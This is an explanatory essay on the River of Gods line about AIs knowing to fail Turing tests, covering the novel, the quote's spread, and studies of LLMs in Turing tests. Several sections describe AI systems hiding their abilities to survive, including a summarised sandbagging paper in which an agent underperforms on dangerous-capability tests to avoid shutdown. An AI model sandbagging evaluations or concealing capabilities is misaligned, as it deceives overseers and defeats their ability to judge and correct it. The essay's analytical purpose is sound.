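# "Any AI smart enough to pass a Turing test is smart enough to know ...": a line from Ian McDonald's novel River of Gods

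## The line in River of Gods

"Any AI smart enough to pass a Turing test is smart ..." is a line from *River of Gods*, a 2004 science-fiction novel by the British writer Ian McDonald. The character who says it is an artificial intelligence. Machines in the novel have a practical reason to fail the test, because the police destroy those clever enough to pass. People now repeat the line, often without its source, when they argue about whether machines could deceive their testers and whether anyone can judge a machine by its behaviour alone.

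The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test, which he called the "imitation game", in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". A human judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to work out which is which. The judge can ask about anything. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) gives the examples of whether a player knows chess and how long the player's hair is. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell it from the person. Turing treated passing as enough to show intelligence, but he did not treat failing as showing a lack of it. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) mentions that a machine might lose because it thinks quite unlike a person. McDonald's character adds that a machine might also lose on purpose.

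McDonald lives in Northern Ireland and began publishing science fiction in 1982, according to SF Encyclopedia's *McDonald, Ian*. *River of Gods* takes place around 15 August 2047, the hundredth anniversary of Indian independence, when India has split into about a dozen states. One of them, Bharat, has its capital at Varanasi on the Ganges and is close to war with its neighbour Awadh over an upstream dam. The first chapter, reprinted on the *River of Gods* page of the book site Worlds Without End, follows a woman's corpse down the river through the city at night, under a pontoon bridge that British engineers built "in the nation before the nation before this one". The monsoon has failed for three years, and a local hotel pays Brahmins a monthly fee to pray for rain every evening.

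The novel won the British Science Fiction Association's award for best novel and was nominated for a Hugo. McDonald returned to its world in a book of stories, *Cyberabad Days* (2009). Yee (2006), in a review also titled *River of Gods*, found no "memorable, novel, or substantial ideas" in the book, which is an odd verdict to read now that one of its sentences is so widely quoted.

### What the law forbids

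McDonald spells AI as "aeai", and aeais are ordinary in his India of 2047. They act in television serials, and the police use them. The Hamilton Laws cap their sentience at the point where a machine could pass the Turing test (Shenoy, 2016, *What'll India look like in 2047?*). An aeai above the cap risks "excommunication", the novel's word for destruction, by officers known as Krishna Cops.

Shenoy puts the cap at Level 3, while a reader's review on the library catalogue site LibraryCat puts it at generation 2.5. The lower figure fits better with Mark Teppo's account in Strange Horizons, in which the machines that alarm the authorities are "Generation Three" aeais and a Krishna Cop spends the book pursuing one. A cap of three would make such a machine legal. Accounts also differ on the law's name, which is the Hamilton Acts in Irenees' *Happy Birthday, India!*. Despite these differences,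 Shenoy and the LibraryCat reader both place the boundary where an aeai becomes able to pass for human in conversation.

The cap that local officers enforce on the aeais of Varanasi comes from outside Bharat. Yee describes it as a treaty obligation, and Grant (2006), in *A journey into India's future*, as a United Nations decree. On Grant's reading, the United States government is behind the decree because it fears that machines above a certain complexity will surpass their makers and perhaps destroy humanity. In the SF Encyclopedia entry's more sardonic version, Indian developers push past limits that a conservative America "permitted" while it tried to hold on to its old privileges.

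It matters for the line that, by these accounts, an aeai breaks the law just by being capable of passing a Turing test, even if it has never taken one or hurt anyone. Fooling a judge in conversation, which earns a machine credit for intelligence in Turing's paper, would give a Krishna Cop in Bharat about the clearest possible proof of the offence.

Mr Nandha is the Krishna Cop readers get to know, and one of the novel's nine or so viewpoint characters. He carries a "god gun", which works on both people and machines, and hunts with his own aeais, named after the Hindu deities Saraswati, Ganesha, Kali and Indra. In one passage, which a reader quotes on LibraryCat, a police sergeant reports that a factory worker ran into an alley shouting about a djinn, a spirit, inside the building. Nandha privately corrects the word. He thinks of the thing in the factory as a meme, a "non-material replicator"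 of the same family as jokes, rumours and nursery rhymes, and not as a someone. Teppo calls him the book's non-believer, the man who works closest to these godlike machines and refuses to see them as anything but a threat.

### The interview

The aeai that speaks the line is a celebrity, a star of the soap opera *Town and Country*. Bharat is addicted to the show, whose cast is entirely computer-generated. McDonald said in SFFWorld's *Interview with Ian McDonald* that artificial intelligences play both the characters and the actors who play them, because gossip about the show matters as much to the public as the show itself. Boing Boing's *Ian McDonald's brilliant new novel, River of Gods* (2004) calls the actors' invented lives a "meta-soap". The actors squabble, marry and misbehave, and fan magazines report on all of it.

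According to Shenoy, the number one soap actor in Bharat tells the journalist Najia Askarzadah that any aeai able to pass a Turing test would know to fail it. The novel uses the word "aeai"; the "AI" in the popular version came later. Najia is a young, ambitious Swedish-Afghan who badly wants to be present while history happens. She gets her wish when N.K. Jivanjee, an opposition politician, uses her without her realising it to try to bring down the government of Bharat. Shenoy notes that Najia misses the importance of the actor's remark, which readers will understand later in the book.

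Teppo mentions an early interview in which an aeai's avatar tells Najia "I am made of memory" and asks her how that makes it different from her. The Turing test line may well come from the same conversation, though neither reviewer quotes the two remarks together. If so, the speaker is an aeai already challenging Najia on how they differ.

The star, an aeai that plays a person for a living, has told Najia that a clever enough aeai could also play a stupid one. The star is famous and works in full public view, so the authorities presumably regard it as safely below the cap. But if an aeai above the cap would know to fail the test, then a failed test does not prove that the star, or any other aeai in Bharat, is legal. A journalist could easily let the remark pass, because it sounds like an entertainer's polished answer and the star speaks only of "any" aeai, without confessing to anything.

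Najia's missing it fits the way McDonald built the book. In the SFFWorld interview, he says the heart of the story is a huge conspiracy, and that conspiracies succeed only when it is very hard for any one person to see the whole. He compares his many narrators to the blind men in the Indian story who each feel a different part of an elephant. Each character holds a piece, the reader puts the pieces together, and several characters reach the end without seeing the larger picture. The line is one of those pieces, and Najia hears it hundreds of pages before she has a use for it.

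In that interview, McDonald talks about aeais only as parts of a story. He introduces the Krishna Cop, the unlicensed machines and the soap opera, and explains that he wanted to write a science-fiction counterpart to Kipling's *Kim*. He doesn't say whether he thinks real machines would hide what they can do, an idea that belongs to a fictional television star in the novel.

### What the plot does with the remark

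In the novel, machines that conceal their abilities exist for some time before anyone starts to worry about them. Teppo describes the Generation Three aeais discovered during the story as minds more than twenty thousand times above the human baseline, spread across the world's networks as large numbers of nodes that act together. A Turing test is a very low bar for such an aeai, which would have to hide most of its ability to seem human and only slightly more to fail.

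Monsen (2007), in a review also titled *River of Gods*, counts among the main characters what may be the most powerful AI of all, which runs several schemes at once towards a goal that stays unclear for most of the story. Irenees adds that the main AI calls itself Brahman, the name in Hindu philosophy for ultimate reality. Monsen reads the aeais as their creators' slaves, who have come to see themselves as self-made and want to be free. Grant places their survival at the heart of the book and suggests that they can stand for any group that suffers discrimination. On either reading, they hide because they want to go on existing, and Nandha's job is to stop them.

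Late in the novel, in a passage that Teppo quotes from page 553, Najia works out why an aeai showed her a part of her childhood that she had suppressed. She decides that it was curious, and that it had not meant to be cruel or to stall for time. She thinks of it as "a djinn made of stories" that wanted to understand something it could believe it had not made up. The phrase recalls *Town and Country*, the endless soap opera performed by aeais that is the most popular entertainment in the book, and so also the celebrity who once gave her an interview. "Djinn" is also the factory worker's word, which Nandha would not accept.

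The scene mirrors her own weakness for drama. In an earlier passage, which a LibraryCat reader quotes, she admits to herself that she loves danger because it looks like an action film, and reminds herself that "Life is not drama." The aeai has the opposite problem, since it has only drama and wants something real. Each has misjudged the other's world, though only the aeai had reason to hide what it was from the other.

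Monsen objects that the characters make much of the theory that aeais are not human and will not think like humans in pursuit of their goals, yet the novel's aeais behave very much like people, or like the gods and monsters that people invent. The objection is fair, and the line is a good example of the problem. A human fugitive would also see that the authorities will destroy him if he shows what he can do, and would play dumb to stay alive. McDonald gives his machines a wish to live, and the plot depends on it. Whether a machine outside the novel would have that wish is a separate question.

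The LibraryCat reader who put the cap at generation 2.5 credits the aeais beyond it with knowing when failure would be "in their interest". This is a careful paraphrase, since the line itself doesn't mention interest. The speaker, an aeai soap star talking to a journalist in Bharat, didn't need to mention it. The Hamilton laws there make it a capital offence for an aeai to be able to pass for human, and Mr Nandha enforces them with a god gun.

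## How the line spread and lost its source

The popular version of the line begins "Any AI", but McDonald's character almost certainly says "Any aeai", using the novel's spelling. Shenoy, who owned the 2005 Pocket Books paperback and wrote about the book for the Indian technology site FactorDaily, printed "aeai". The novel's narration also uses "aeai" in the sentences that Mark Teppo copied from page 553 for Strange Horizons.

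Shenoy makes other mistakes in the same column, calling the book "River of Dreams" at one point and spelling N.K. Jivanjee's surname "Jeevanji". But "aeai" is unlikely to be a typing error, whereas anyone quoting the line to people who haven't read the novel has a good reason to change it to "AI".

Goodreads' *River of Gods Quotes*, a page of sentences that users of the book-review site have saved from the novel, includes the line twice, once with "AI" and once with "[AI]". Square brackets normally mark a word that the quoter has replaced, so whoever posted the bracketed version presumably knew that the book used a different word. In the other version, nothing marks the change. Goodreads is a poor guide to exact wording in any case, since one of the ten quotations on the page is just the word "to." An accurate quotation of McDonald would use "aeai" or keep the brackets.

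"Aeai" and "AI" sound the same when read aloud, because "aeai" is the letters A and I written out as a word. But the spelling "aeai" is specific to this novel, so a reader who doesn't recognize it has to find out what it means, which leads to Bharat, the Hamilton laws and the Krishna Cops. Readers already know "AI" as the everyday name for the chatbots on their phones. Changing "aeai" to "AI" therefore makes the line read as a general claim about machines, including the ones people use now, instead of a line from fiction.

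The line passes easily as general wisdom because it names no person or place, uses the present tense, and opens with "any". Most of the other passages on the Goodreads page would not pass so easily. In one, Thomas Lull admires Indian trains. Another, in which Najia feels a friend's "subdermal activators" against her forearm, is clearly fiction.

### The record of quotation

Simon & Schuster published *River of Gods* in Britain in January 2004, and some early readers wrote about its outlawed machines without singling out this line. *EPS Review #115* (2005) praises the fussy Krishna Cop and mentions that he destroys over-clever machines. The reviewer writes "AIs" instead of McDonald's "aeais", so his spelling was already dropping out of summaries of the book within two years. Teppo, whose review shows the cover of the 2006 American edition, quotes a different remark, in which an aeai tells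 Najia about being made of memory.

The LibraryCat paraphrase that keeps the aeais' motive clearly echoes the line. It dates from about 2011, seven years after the novel came out. The reader uses no quotation marks and may not have been quoting deliberately, but "smart enough to pass a Turing Test" matches the novel word for word.

The earliest dated, word-for-word quotation found so far is in Shenoy's column of 16 December 2016, almost thirteen years after the novel's publication. Earlier ones may well exist, since many blogs and forums from the 2000s have vanished. The two Goodreads entries show no posting date, so either could be older than Shenoy's column.

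Shenoy's column is also the fullest attribution on record. It names the novel, McDonald, the soap star who speaks and the journalist who listens, and it explains the Hamilton laws just before quoting the line. Shenoy was recommending the novel, not making a case about real machines. But the column also repeats the line as a pull quote, which adds "(AI)" after "aeai" and leaves out the speaker, the journalist and the laws. Someone who copied only the pull quote would have roughly the version now on Goodreads.

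The "AI" version has its own Goodreads page, *Any AI smart enough to pass a Turing test is smart enough*. In a copy stored in December 2025, 72 members had liked the quotation, while the novel has about 6,200 ratings on the site. The likes come only from people who found the quotation on Goodreads, so they don't measure how many people repeat it elsewhere.

Both Goodreads versions and Shenoy credit *River of Gods*. In this small record, nobody credits the line to Turing, another scientist or another novelist, and there is no clear case of someone quoting it without credit. This doesn't match the line's reputation as a saying without a known source.

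The record probably overstates how often people credit the line. Quotation sites list every sentence under a book, so their entries include a source by default. Uses in conversation or halfway down a comment thread are much harder to find. Uncredited uses surely exist, but the evidence doesn't show that they are more common than credited ones.

Quotations of the line leave out the speaker and the novel's AI law much more consistently than they leave out the title. Goodreads accurately credits it to "Ian McDonald, River of Gods", but a reader would naturally take it for McDonald's own opinion about artificial intelligence. He gave the line to a fictional celebrity in a country where the police destroy machines that can pass the test.

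### A dismissal, a joke and a warning

Goodreads also files the line by subject, under *Turing Test Quotes*, where it is both the first of eight entries and, with its brackets, the last. Some of the entries in between are hostile to the test. One, from *The Lost Superpowers of Ancient Humanity*, calls it "one of the silliest tests ever to be taken seriously" and compares a machine that passes to a mechanical duck built to quack. In another, from *Silently and Very Fast*, the criticism is that the test rewards only perfect mimicry and leaves no room for a new kind of mind.

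The duck passage is about machines that pass the Turing test without deserving to, whereas McDonald's soap star is talking about machines that deserve to pass and don't. A reader scrolling down a list of quotations could easily miss the difference and take the line as one more dig at the test, because both quotations seem to imply that nobody should trust it.

The same list includes a joke from *The Long War*, a novel by Terry Pratchett and Stephen Baxter. A character named Lobsang proposes a "Turin test", in which he and a companion both pray for an hour and see whether God can tell the difference. *The turing test*, a satirical column from The New Zealand Initiative, jokes about deliberate failure without using McDonald's wording. It imagines a "premium version" of a chatbot that forgets basic geography, muddles its wars and starts furious arguments about subjects it barely understands.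 In the column, machines have become so much more sensible than people that they must now fail the test on purpose to protect human pride.

The column conflates pretending in order to pass the test with pretending in order to fail it. A chatbot that gets its geography wrong to seem human is trying to pass. Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine playing the imitation game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect sums would give it away. An aeai in Bharat would need much the same skill, but would use it to make the judge identify it as a machine. The motives differ too, because the column's chatbots play dumb to spare people's feelings, while McDonald's aeais would do it to survive.

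The best example of a warning is a saying that people could easily confuse with McDonald's. It runs roughly: don't fear the computer that passes the Turing test, fear the one that fails it on purpose. Holden's *AI Turing Test*, an entry in a folklore archive at Dartmouth College, records a version as a meme from Reddit. Holden calls it a "superstition" and explains that a robot that failed a test on purpose to trick people could think for itself and would mean harm.

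The meme's origin is unknown. In the entry, Holden left the date of collection and the country of origin blank, named no author and did not mention McDonald. Holden noted that Reddit began in 2005, so a post there must be later than the novel, but the saying could have circulated elsewhere first. Holden connected the meme with the film *I, Robot*, in which robots meant to serve people turn on them. Someone who had seen the film and knew about the Turing test could have coined the saying without reading *River of Gods*.

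The two sayings also differ in content. McDonald's sentence is about what a clever machine would know, and it leaves open whether the machine would act on that knowledge. In the meme, the machine has already failed on purpose, and the listener is meant to be afraid. The meme is a human's warning to other humans, while in the novel a machine makes the remark to a human, who doesn't think much of it. Holden's gloss gives the machine's motive as ill will, which is wrong for Bharat, where an aeai could fail a Turing test simply because it doesn't want to die.

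### Older machines with something to hide

Clever machines that keep secrets appeared in science fiction before McDonald's novel. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the best-known computer in science fiction, deceives the crew about a good deal, but never about its intelligence. It has no reason to, because the crew already know how clever it is and rely on it. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes Arthur C. Clarke's description of HAL from the late 1960s, which explains Turing's idea and adds that "HAL could pass the Turing test with ease." Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, advised Clarke and the director Stanley Kubrick on the screenplay.

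Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) comes closer. Mike, the computer that runs much of the Moon's colony, has become conscious, and at first only a repairman called Mannie knows. When Mike issues a janitor an absurdly large pay cheque as a joke, the colonial authorities assume the computer has a fault and send for Mannie to fix it. They go on treating Mike as equipment, which helps him and Mannie greatly when they join a revolution against the authorities.

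Heinlein's computer, Mike, hides its mind from the people in charge nearly forty years before McDonald's aeais do. But no law forbids a computer to become self-aware, and nobody gives Mike a test that it could fail. Instead, Mike in effect passes a Turing test when it invents a human revolutionary leader, Adam Selene, and plays him over the telephone and on video, convincing much of the Moon that he is real.

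The police come from a different source, William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), in which a force named after Turing keeps artificial intelligences within limits. That force clearly resembles the Krishna Cops. One reader on LibraryCat found that the aeais recalled the AIs in *Neuromancer*, and another pictured Gibson hovering over McDonald's shoulder as he wrote. In Gibson's novel, an AI called Wintermute manipulates a crew of humans into helping it escape its limits, and it has to keep this plan secret from the armed Turing police.

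Gibson's police, though, step in when an AI tries to make itself more intelligent, and don't much care whether it can pass for a person. In *Neuromancer*, Wintermute speaks through personalities borrowed from people. *Criteria for Consciousness, Selfhood, Personality and Estrangement in William Gibson's Neuromancer*, an essay on the novel, argues that without one it would probably fail a Turing test, because it could not reproduce ordinary human behaviour. McDonald's soap star points out that a judge could be wrong to assume, as judges normally would, that an AI failed because it was unable to pass.

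Shenoy compares the Krishna Cops to the police in *Blade Runner*, the 1982 film about artificial humans called replicants. The comparison suits the officers, who also kill the machines they catch, better than it suits the test. In the film, police question a suspect and measure involuntary reactions such as the widening of the pupil, and a replicant on Earth has to pass for human to stay alive. In McDonald's novel, however, an aeai in Bharat is in danger if it passes for human.

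A passage from Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, also among the Turing test quotations on Goodreads, describes a situation closer to that of the replicants. Harari connects the test with Turing's own life as a gay man in a Britain that prosecuted homosexuality, where his safety depended on passing for straight every day. A court convicted him in 1952. An aeai above the cap is also trying to pass, but as a simpler machine than it is, and failing a Turing test would help it.

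These earlier stories contain most of the elements McDonald used: a computer that hides its mind, a police force for AIs and a test that decides who dies. None of them has a machine that could pass a Turing test but benefits from failing it. A less famous story from before 2004 may have used that idea first, since science fiction writers had been writing about secretive computers for decades.

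## The argument inside the line

People who repeat the line may mean either of two things. On the weak reading, a machine able to pass a Turing test would also understand that it could fail one on purpose. On the strong reading, it would fail on purpose.

McDonald's wording falls between them. To "know to" do something usually means knowing that doing it is sensible, as a child knows to look both ways before crossing a road. The phrase implies a reason. The child's is traffic, and for an aeai in Bharat it is the Krishna Cops. Without that reason, deliberate failure starts to sound like a result of intelligence alone.

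### What deliberate failure requires

The weak reading is plausible if the test is demanding. A judge may ask what the contestant would say to be taken for a machine. Most people could answer, so a machine that couldn't would risk giving itself away. A machine that can pass hours of such questioning almost certainly understands how it could fail.

A lenient test requires much less. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes the winner of the 1991 Loebner Prize, the first in a series of Turing test contests, as a "mindless program" that misled judges with tricks such as imitating typing errors. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine with no intelligence that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the Turing test mentions it under the nickname "Blockhead". Neither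 program would know to fail a test, but they don't count against the line because the words "smart enough" limit it to machines that would pass because they are intelligent.

The strong reading needs more than understanding. To fail on purpose and get away with it, a machine must:

- be able to pass the test;
- recognise that it is taking one;
- foresee what will happen after each result;
- have a goal that failing would serve;
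- fail convincingly, so that the examiners put the result down to a lack of ability.

Greater intelligence would help with nearly all of these. A clever machine could notice that a conversation feels like an interrogation and work out what the examiners are likely to do with the result. But it would need some information to start from, since no aeai could deduce the Hamilton laws without having heard of them.

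Intelligence doesn't by itself make a machine want to survive, however. A machine could understand that passing will lead to its destruction, have no preference about that, and answer every question as well as it can. McDonald's aeais want to go on existing, so the law in Bharat gives them a reason to fail.

Failing convincingly is also harder than failing. The easiest way for a machine to fail is to announce that it is a machine, but a witty and perceptive announcement would reveal the ability it needed to hide. An aeai above the cap would have to pass for a simpler one, both during the test and outside it. A Krishna Cop who saw it fail the test and later outwit a lawyer would conclude that it had failed on purpose.

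### When failing is the better choice

Whether a machine has reason to fail the test depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose a machine wants only to survive and can choose whether to pass. Its examiners follow one of two policies.

| Examiners' policy | Chance of survival after passing | Chance of survival after failing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy machines that seem too clever | 10% | 95% | Fail |
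| Scrap machines that seem useless | 90% | 20% | Pass |

The machine is equally intelligent and has the same goal in both rows, but the strong reading is right about it only when the examiners fear clever machines rather than want them.

If the examiners destroy clever machines, a machine should fail deliberately even if it is bad at faking, though many such machines would be caught. Suppose the examiners detect a deliberate failure with probability *c* and always destroy the machine when they do, and that it has a 95% chance of surviving otherwise. Its overall chance of survival is then 0.95 × (1 − *c*), which stays above the 10% it would get by passing until *c* reaches about 89%.

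A machine might also be unsure which policy its examiners follow. If it gives probability *p* to the policy of destroying clever machines, its chance of surviving is 0.9 − 0.8*p* if it passes and 0.2 + 0.75*p* if it fails. Failing is therefore the better choice when *p* is above about 45%. A machine with bad information about its examiners could deliberately fail when passing would have given it a better chance of survival.

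*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) works out a similar case in more detail. Researchers use "sandbagging" to mean deliberate underperformance. In the paper's model, an AI agent faces a series of tasks that measure how dangerous it is. Each action earns a score, which is also the agent's reward, so the agent prefers the action with the highest average score. If the running total reaches a limit, the examiners shut the agent down or retrain it. Otherwise they release it, and it can take its preferred action unsupervised for a further period. A high total is therefore bad for the agent, as passing a Turing test is for an aeai in Bharat.

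At any point in the test, the value of the agent's best plan is the reward it expects from the remaining tasks plus its probability of surviving until release times the reward it would collect afterward. The longer the period after release, the more it gains by holding back now.

In simulations with 50 tasks, the favourite action averaged 78.4 points and the tamest action averaged 2.4. With a total limit of 1,000 points, the agent took its favourite action for roughly the first five to ten tasks, then mixed in lower-scoring ones. With a limit of 200, which the favourite action would exceed by the third task on average, the agent switched sooner and used the tamest action much more.

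This agent doesn't want to live for its own sake. It avoids shutdown because shutdown would end its rewards, and a machine with almost any long-term goal would have a similar reason to stay running. That supports the strong reading, because the machine doesn't need a goal as specific as the aeais' wish to live. But Dyer and colleagues give their agent a goal and knowledge of the rules at the outset, then show mathematically what a rational agent would do with them. A machine that cared only about answering the present question well would have no reason to hold back.

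### Turing's deliberate mistakes

Turing also expected a machine to perform below its ability, but in order to pass the test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he writes that it would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes "calculated to confuse the interrogator".

The paper seems to contain an example. One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 to 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the answer given is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. According to IEEE Spectrum, so brilliant a mathematician is unlikely to have left the error there by accident, and he may have hidden it for alert readers to find.

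Turing doesn't comment on the sum, so the error may be a plain slip. If he chose it, he chose well, because anyone who adds the two numbers by hand and forgets to carry the 1 from the tens to the hundreds will get 105621. That makes it a very suitable mistake for a machine posing as a person. Turing remarks that a malfunction would probably show itself through an unsuitable sort of mistake.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, point out that a machine would have to understand human limits and biases thoroughly to imitate them. That understanding would also help it fail the test believably.

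An AI can have the skill to fail the test without having a motive to, though. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 passed the test in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) with the help of instructions to play a particular character. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human*, these included making typos and being bad at maths, so the decision to make the model look less capable came from people.

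Turing assumes that the machine will try to give the answers a person would naturally give. He allows that its best strategy might be something other than imitating a person, but he thinks this is unlikely to matter much and chooses not to discuss the theory of the game. He doesn't consider a machine that would rather lose, the possibility McDonald's soap star raises.

Turing acknowledges that a machine might think, but so differently from people that it fails his test. He compares it to a man trying to pass for a machine, whose slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. He calls this objection "a very strong one" and answers only that nobody need worry about it if a machine plays the game well, so the objection still applies to a machine that fails.

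### Why a machine might fail

The most familiar reason a machine fails a Turing test is that it can't keep up a convincing conversation. But a machine can also fail by showing more knowledge than judges expect of a human. At the 1991 Loebner contest, judges three times mistook a human participant, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, reports that at least one of them thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. A machine that knew as much and had no sense of when to hold back would be judged a computer for the same reason.

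In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) builds a general argument on cases like this. Kabbach interprets the test as measuring average human intelligence, mistakes included, while developers train language models to be as correct and capable as possible. A model that keeps improving this way would at first be too bad to seem human, then good enough, and finally too good to pass.

Kabbach cites an experiment in which judges identified ChatGPT because it seemed too smart. *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2026) disputes that experiment's central claims. Kabbach also accepts that developers could train a model to make ordinary human mistakes. The argument is about what developers currently aim for, and a developer who wanted a chatbot to pass convincingly as human would have a different aim.

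A brilliant machine that fails in this way has shown the judge too much and hidden nothing, so it doesn't prove the line, even if it seems to. If it can't tone itself down, it can't pass, and the line doesn't apply to it, however clever it is in other respects.

A machine that could have passed might also choose to fail out of honesty. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes hypothetical machines that refuse on moral grounds to lie or pretend. If a judge asked one of them whether it was a machine, it would say yes and fail at once. It would fit the strong reading exactly, although an aeai in Bharat would fail in order to deceive the police.

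### What a failure tells the judge

A judge who sees only the word "fail" can't tell which of these causes produced it. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* treats test results as inductive evidence, which should move an observer's confidence up or down without settling the question. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. For a machine that may be concealing its ability, the rule is:

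P(concealer | fail) = P(concealer) × P(fail | concealer) ÷ P(fail)

The probability that a failed machine is a concealer equals the concealers' share of all failures. Suppose that 1% of machines are concealers, which could pass the test but always fail on purpose. Among 10,000 machines, there are then 100 concealers and 9,900 others. If 95% of the others also fail, there are 9,405 genuine failures and 9,505 failures in total. Seeing a machine fail therefore raises the judge's estimate that it is a concealer only from 1% to 100 in 9,505, or about 1.05%.

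If only 30% of the others fail, there are 2,970 genuine failures and the probability rises to about 3.3%. If only 1% fail, it rises to just over 50%. So a failure is suspicious when the judge had good reason to expect a pass.

In Bharat the judge would have no such reason. Practically all legal aeais fail, and an illegal one that fails looks just like them.

Under Bayes' rule, a pass and a failure can't both strengthen the same suspicion. The line therefore doesn't justify distrusting every result on the grounds that a machine that passes is cunning enough to fool the judge and one that fails is cunning enough to hide. The judge's confidence before the test must equal the average of the possible levels afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example with 95% genuine failures, a failure raises the probability of concealment from 1% to 1.05%, and a pass lowers it to zero.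 The rise is tiny because failure is so common, but even a tiny rise must be balanced by a possible fall. Someone who grows more suspicious whatever the machine does has made a mistake that no test could correct.

Suspicion can be tested when it predicts something specific. The survival example suggests one test, which is to change the stakes. A machine that can't pass will fail whatever the stakes. One that is hiding its ability in order to survive should start passing once it believes the examiners will scrap it for failing, though a wary machine might not believe them.

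Dyer and colleagues propose another method, a statistical test meant to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence using only the sequence of scores. In their simulations with the generous limit, the sandbagging agent scored high at first and then dropped. An agent that lacked the ability wouldn't have started so well.

### A subject with something to lose

The line is strongest as a point about effort. A behavioural test measures what a subject can do only if the subject is trying, and examiners usually assume it is, because most people who sit an exam want to do well. If a good result would harm the subject, a low score may reflect its interests more than its ability. A high score on a demanding test is still good evidence of ability, because holding back can't produce one.

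During the Vietnam War, the American military had to deal with the possibility that people would fail a test on purpose. A man who scored low enough on the Armed Forces Qualification Test could escape the draft, so a clever man who didn't want to fight had a reason to get the answers wrong. According to Task & Purpose, the military responded with "administrative acceptance", which let induction centres take men from the lowest category if they seemed brighter than their scores suggested. Under Project 100,000, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's programme that lowered the entry standards, 30,301 men from that category entered the forces this way.

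That figure doesn't show how many of them had been faking. An examiner who stops believing low scores will catch some fakers, but may also send men to war who tried their best and failed.

Some clever people had a reason to fail the military draft test, but that doesn't show that clever people fail tests in general. Dyer and colleagues describe safety tests that would put an AI system in much the same position, because a high score for dangerous abilities could lead its developers to retrain it or shut it down.

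## What tests of real AI systems show

Language models have passed Turing tests when people told them to, which is some evidence against the strong reading. Safety tests are closer to an aeai's situation. Researchers have good evidence that models often notice these tests, but much less evidence about what they do then.

### Models told to pass

Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released the results of their Turing test of GPT-4.5 in March 2025. *PNAS* published an extended version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. In each round, a judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes. Participants played four rounds as the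 judge and four as the human contestant, which produced 1,023 usable games.

The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two sets of instructions each. The short set told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. It also included the rules and some recent news. The long set added the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the short instructions, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

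The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. A judge who guessed would do so half the time.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

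With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in nearly three games out of four. Without it, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both did clearly worse than chance against the students. They also did worse than chance against the Prolific participants, but by a margin small enough to be luck.

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and lengthened the conversations from five minutes to a fixed 15. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

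In the five-minute games, most judges made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges were unusually accurate when they decided a contestant was human because it didn't know something they thought any AI would know. A model therefore had to hide some of its knowledge to pass, much as Turing expected a machine to get sums wrong deliberately. ELIZA won some games in a similar way, because judges thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

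### The stricter test at Canterbury

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, object that earlier experiments, including two by Jones and Bergen, didn't follow Turing's instructions. Turing mentioned five minutes of questioning in a prediction about how well computers would play in about fifty years, but he didn't make it a rule of the game. He also suggested a different pass mark, based on a game in which a man pretends to be a woman: judges should go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place.

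Temtsin and colleagues therefore ran each game 37 times, with no time limit, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The judge sat in one room with two laptops, one for each contestant. In the computer game, the researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments because Turing wanted judges who weren't experts on machines.

Judges correctly identified the computer, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games and the man in 16 of 37. A machine passes under this scoring if judges identify it no more often than the man, so GPT-4-Turbo failed badly.

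The researchers chose GPT-4-Turbo partly by asking candidate chatbots "Are you a bot?" and rejecting any that said yes. An AI that wanted to fail the test could have said yes and been rejected before any judge talked to it.

The 15-minute replication answers part of this objection. Fifteen minutes is still a limit, but judges with three times as long did no better than guessing against GPT-5 or LLaMa. They were right in 41% of games against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa, close to the Canterbury judges' 43% against men posing as women. This makes the time limit an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, though the two studies used different people and rules, so the match doesn't prove that GPT-5 would have passed at Canterbury.

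The choice of model probably explains more of it. Jones and Bergen mention that judges in earlier three-party tests correctly identified older models as AI over 90% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo's instructions may also have hurt its performance, since they required formal replies of no more than two sentences with frequent grammatical mistakes, a style few students use.

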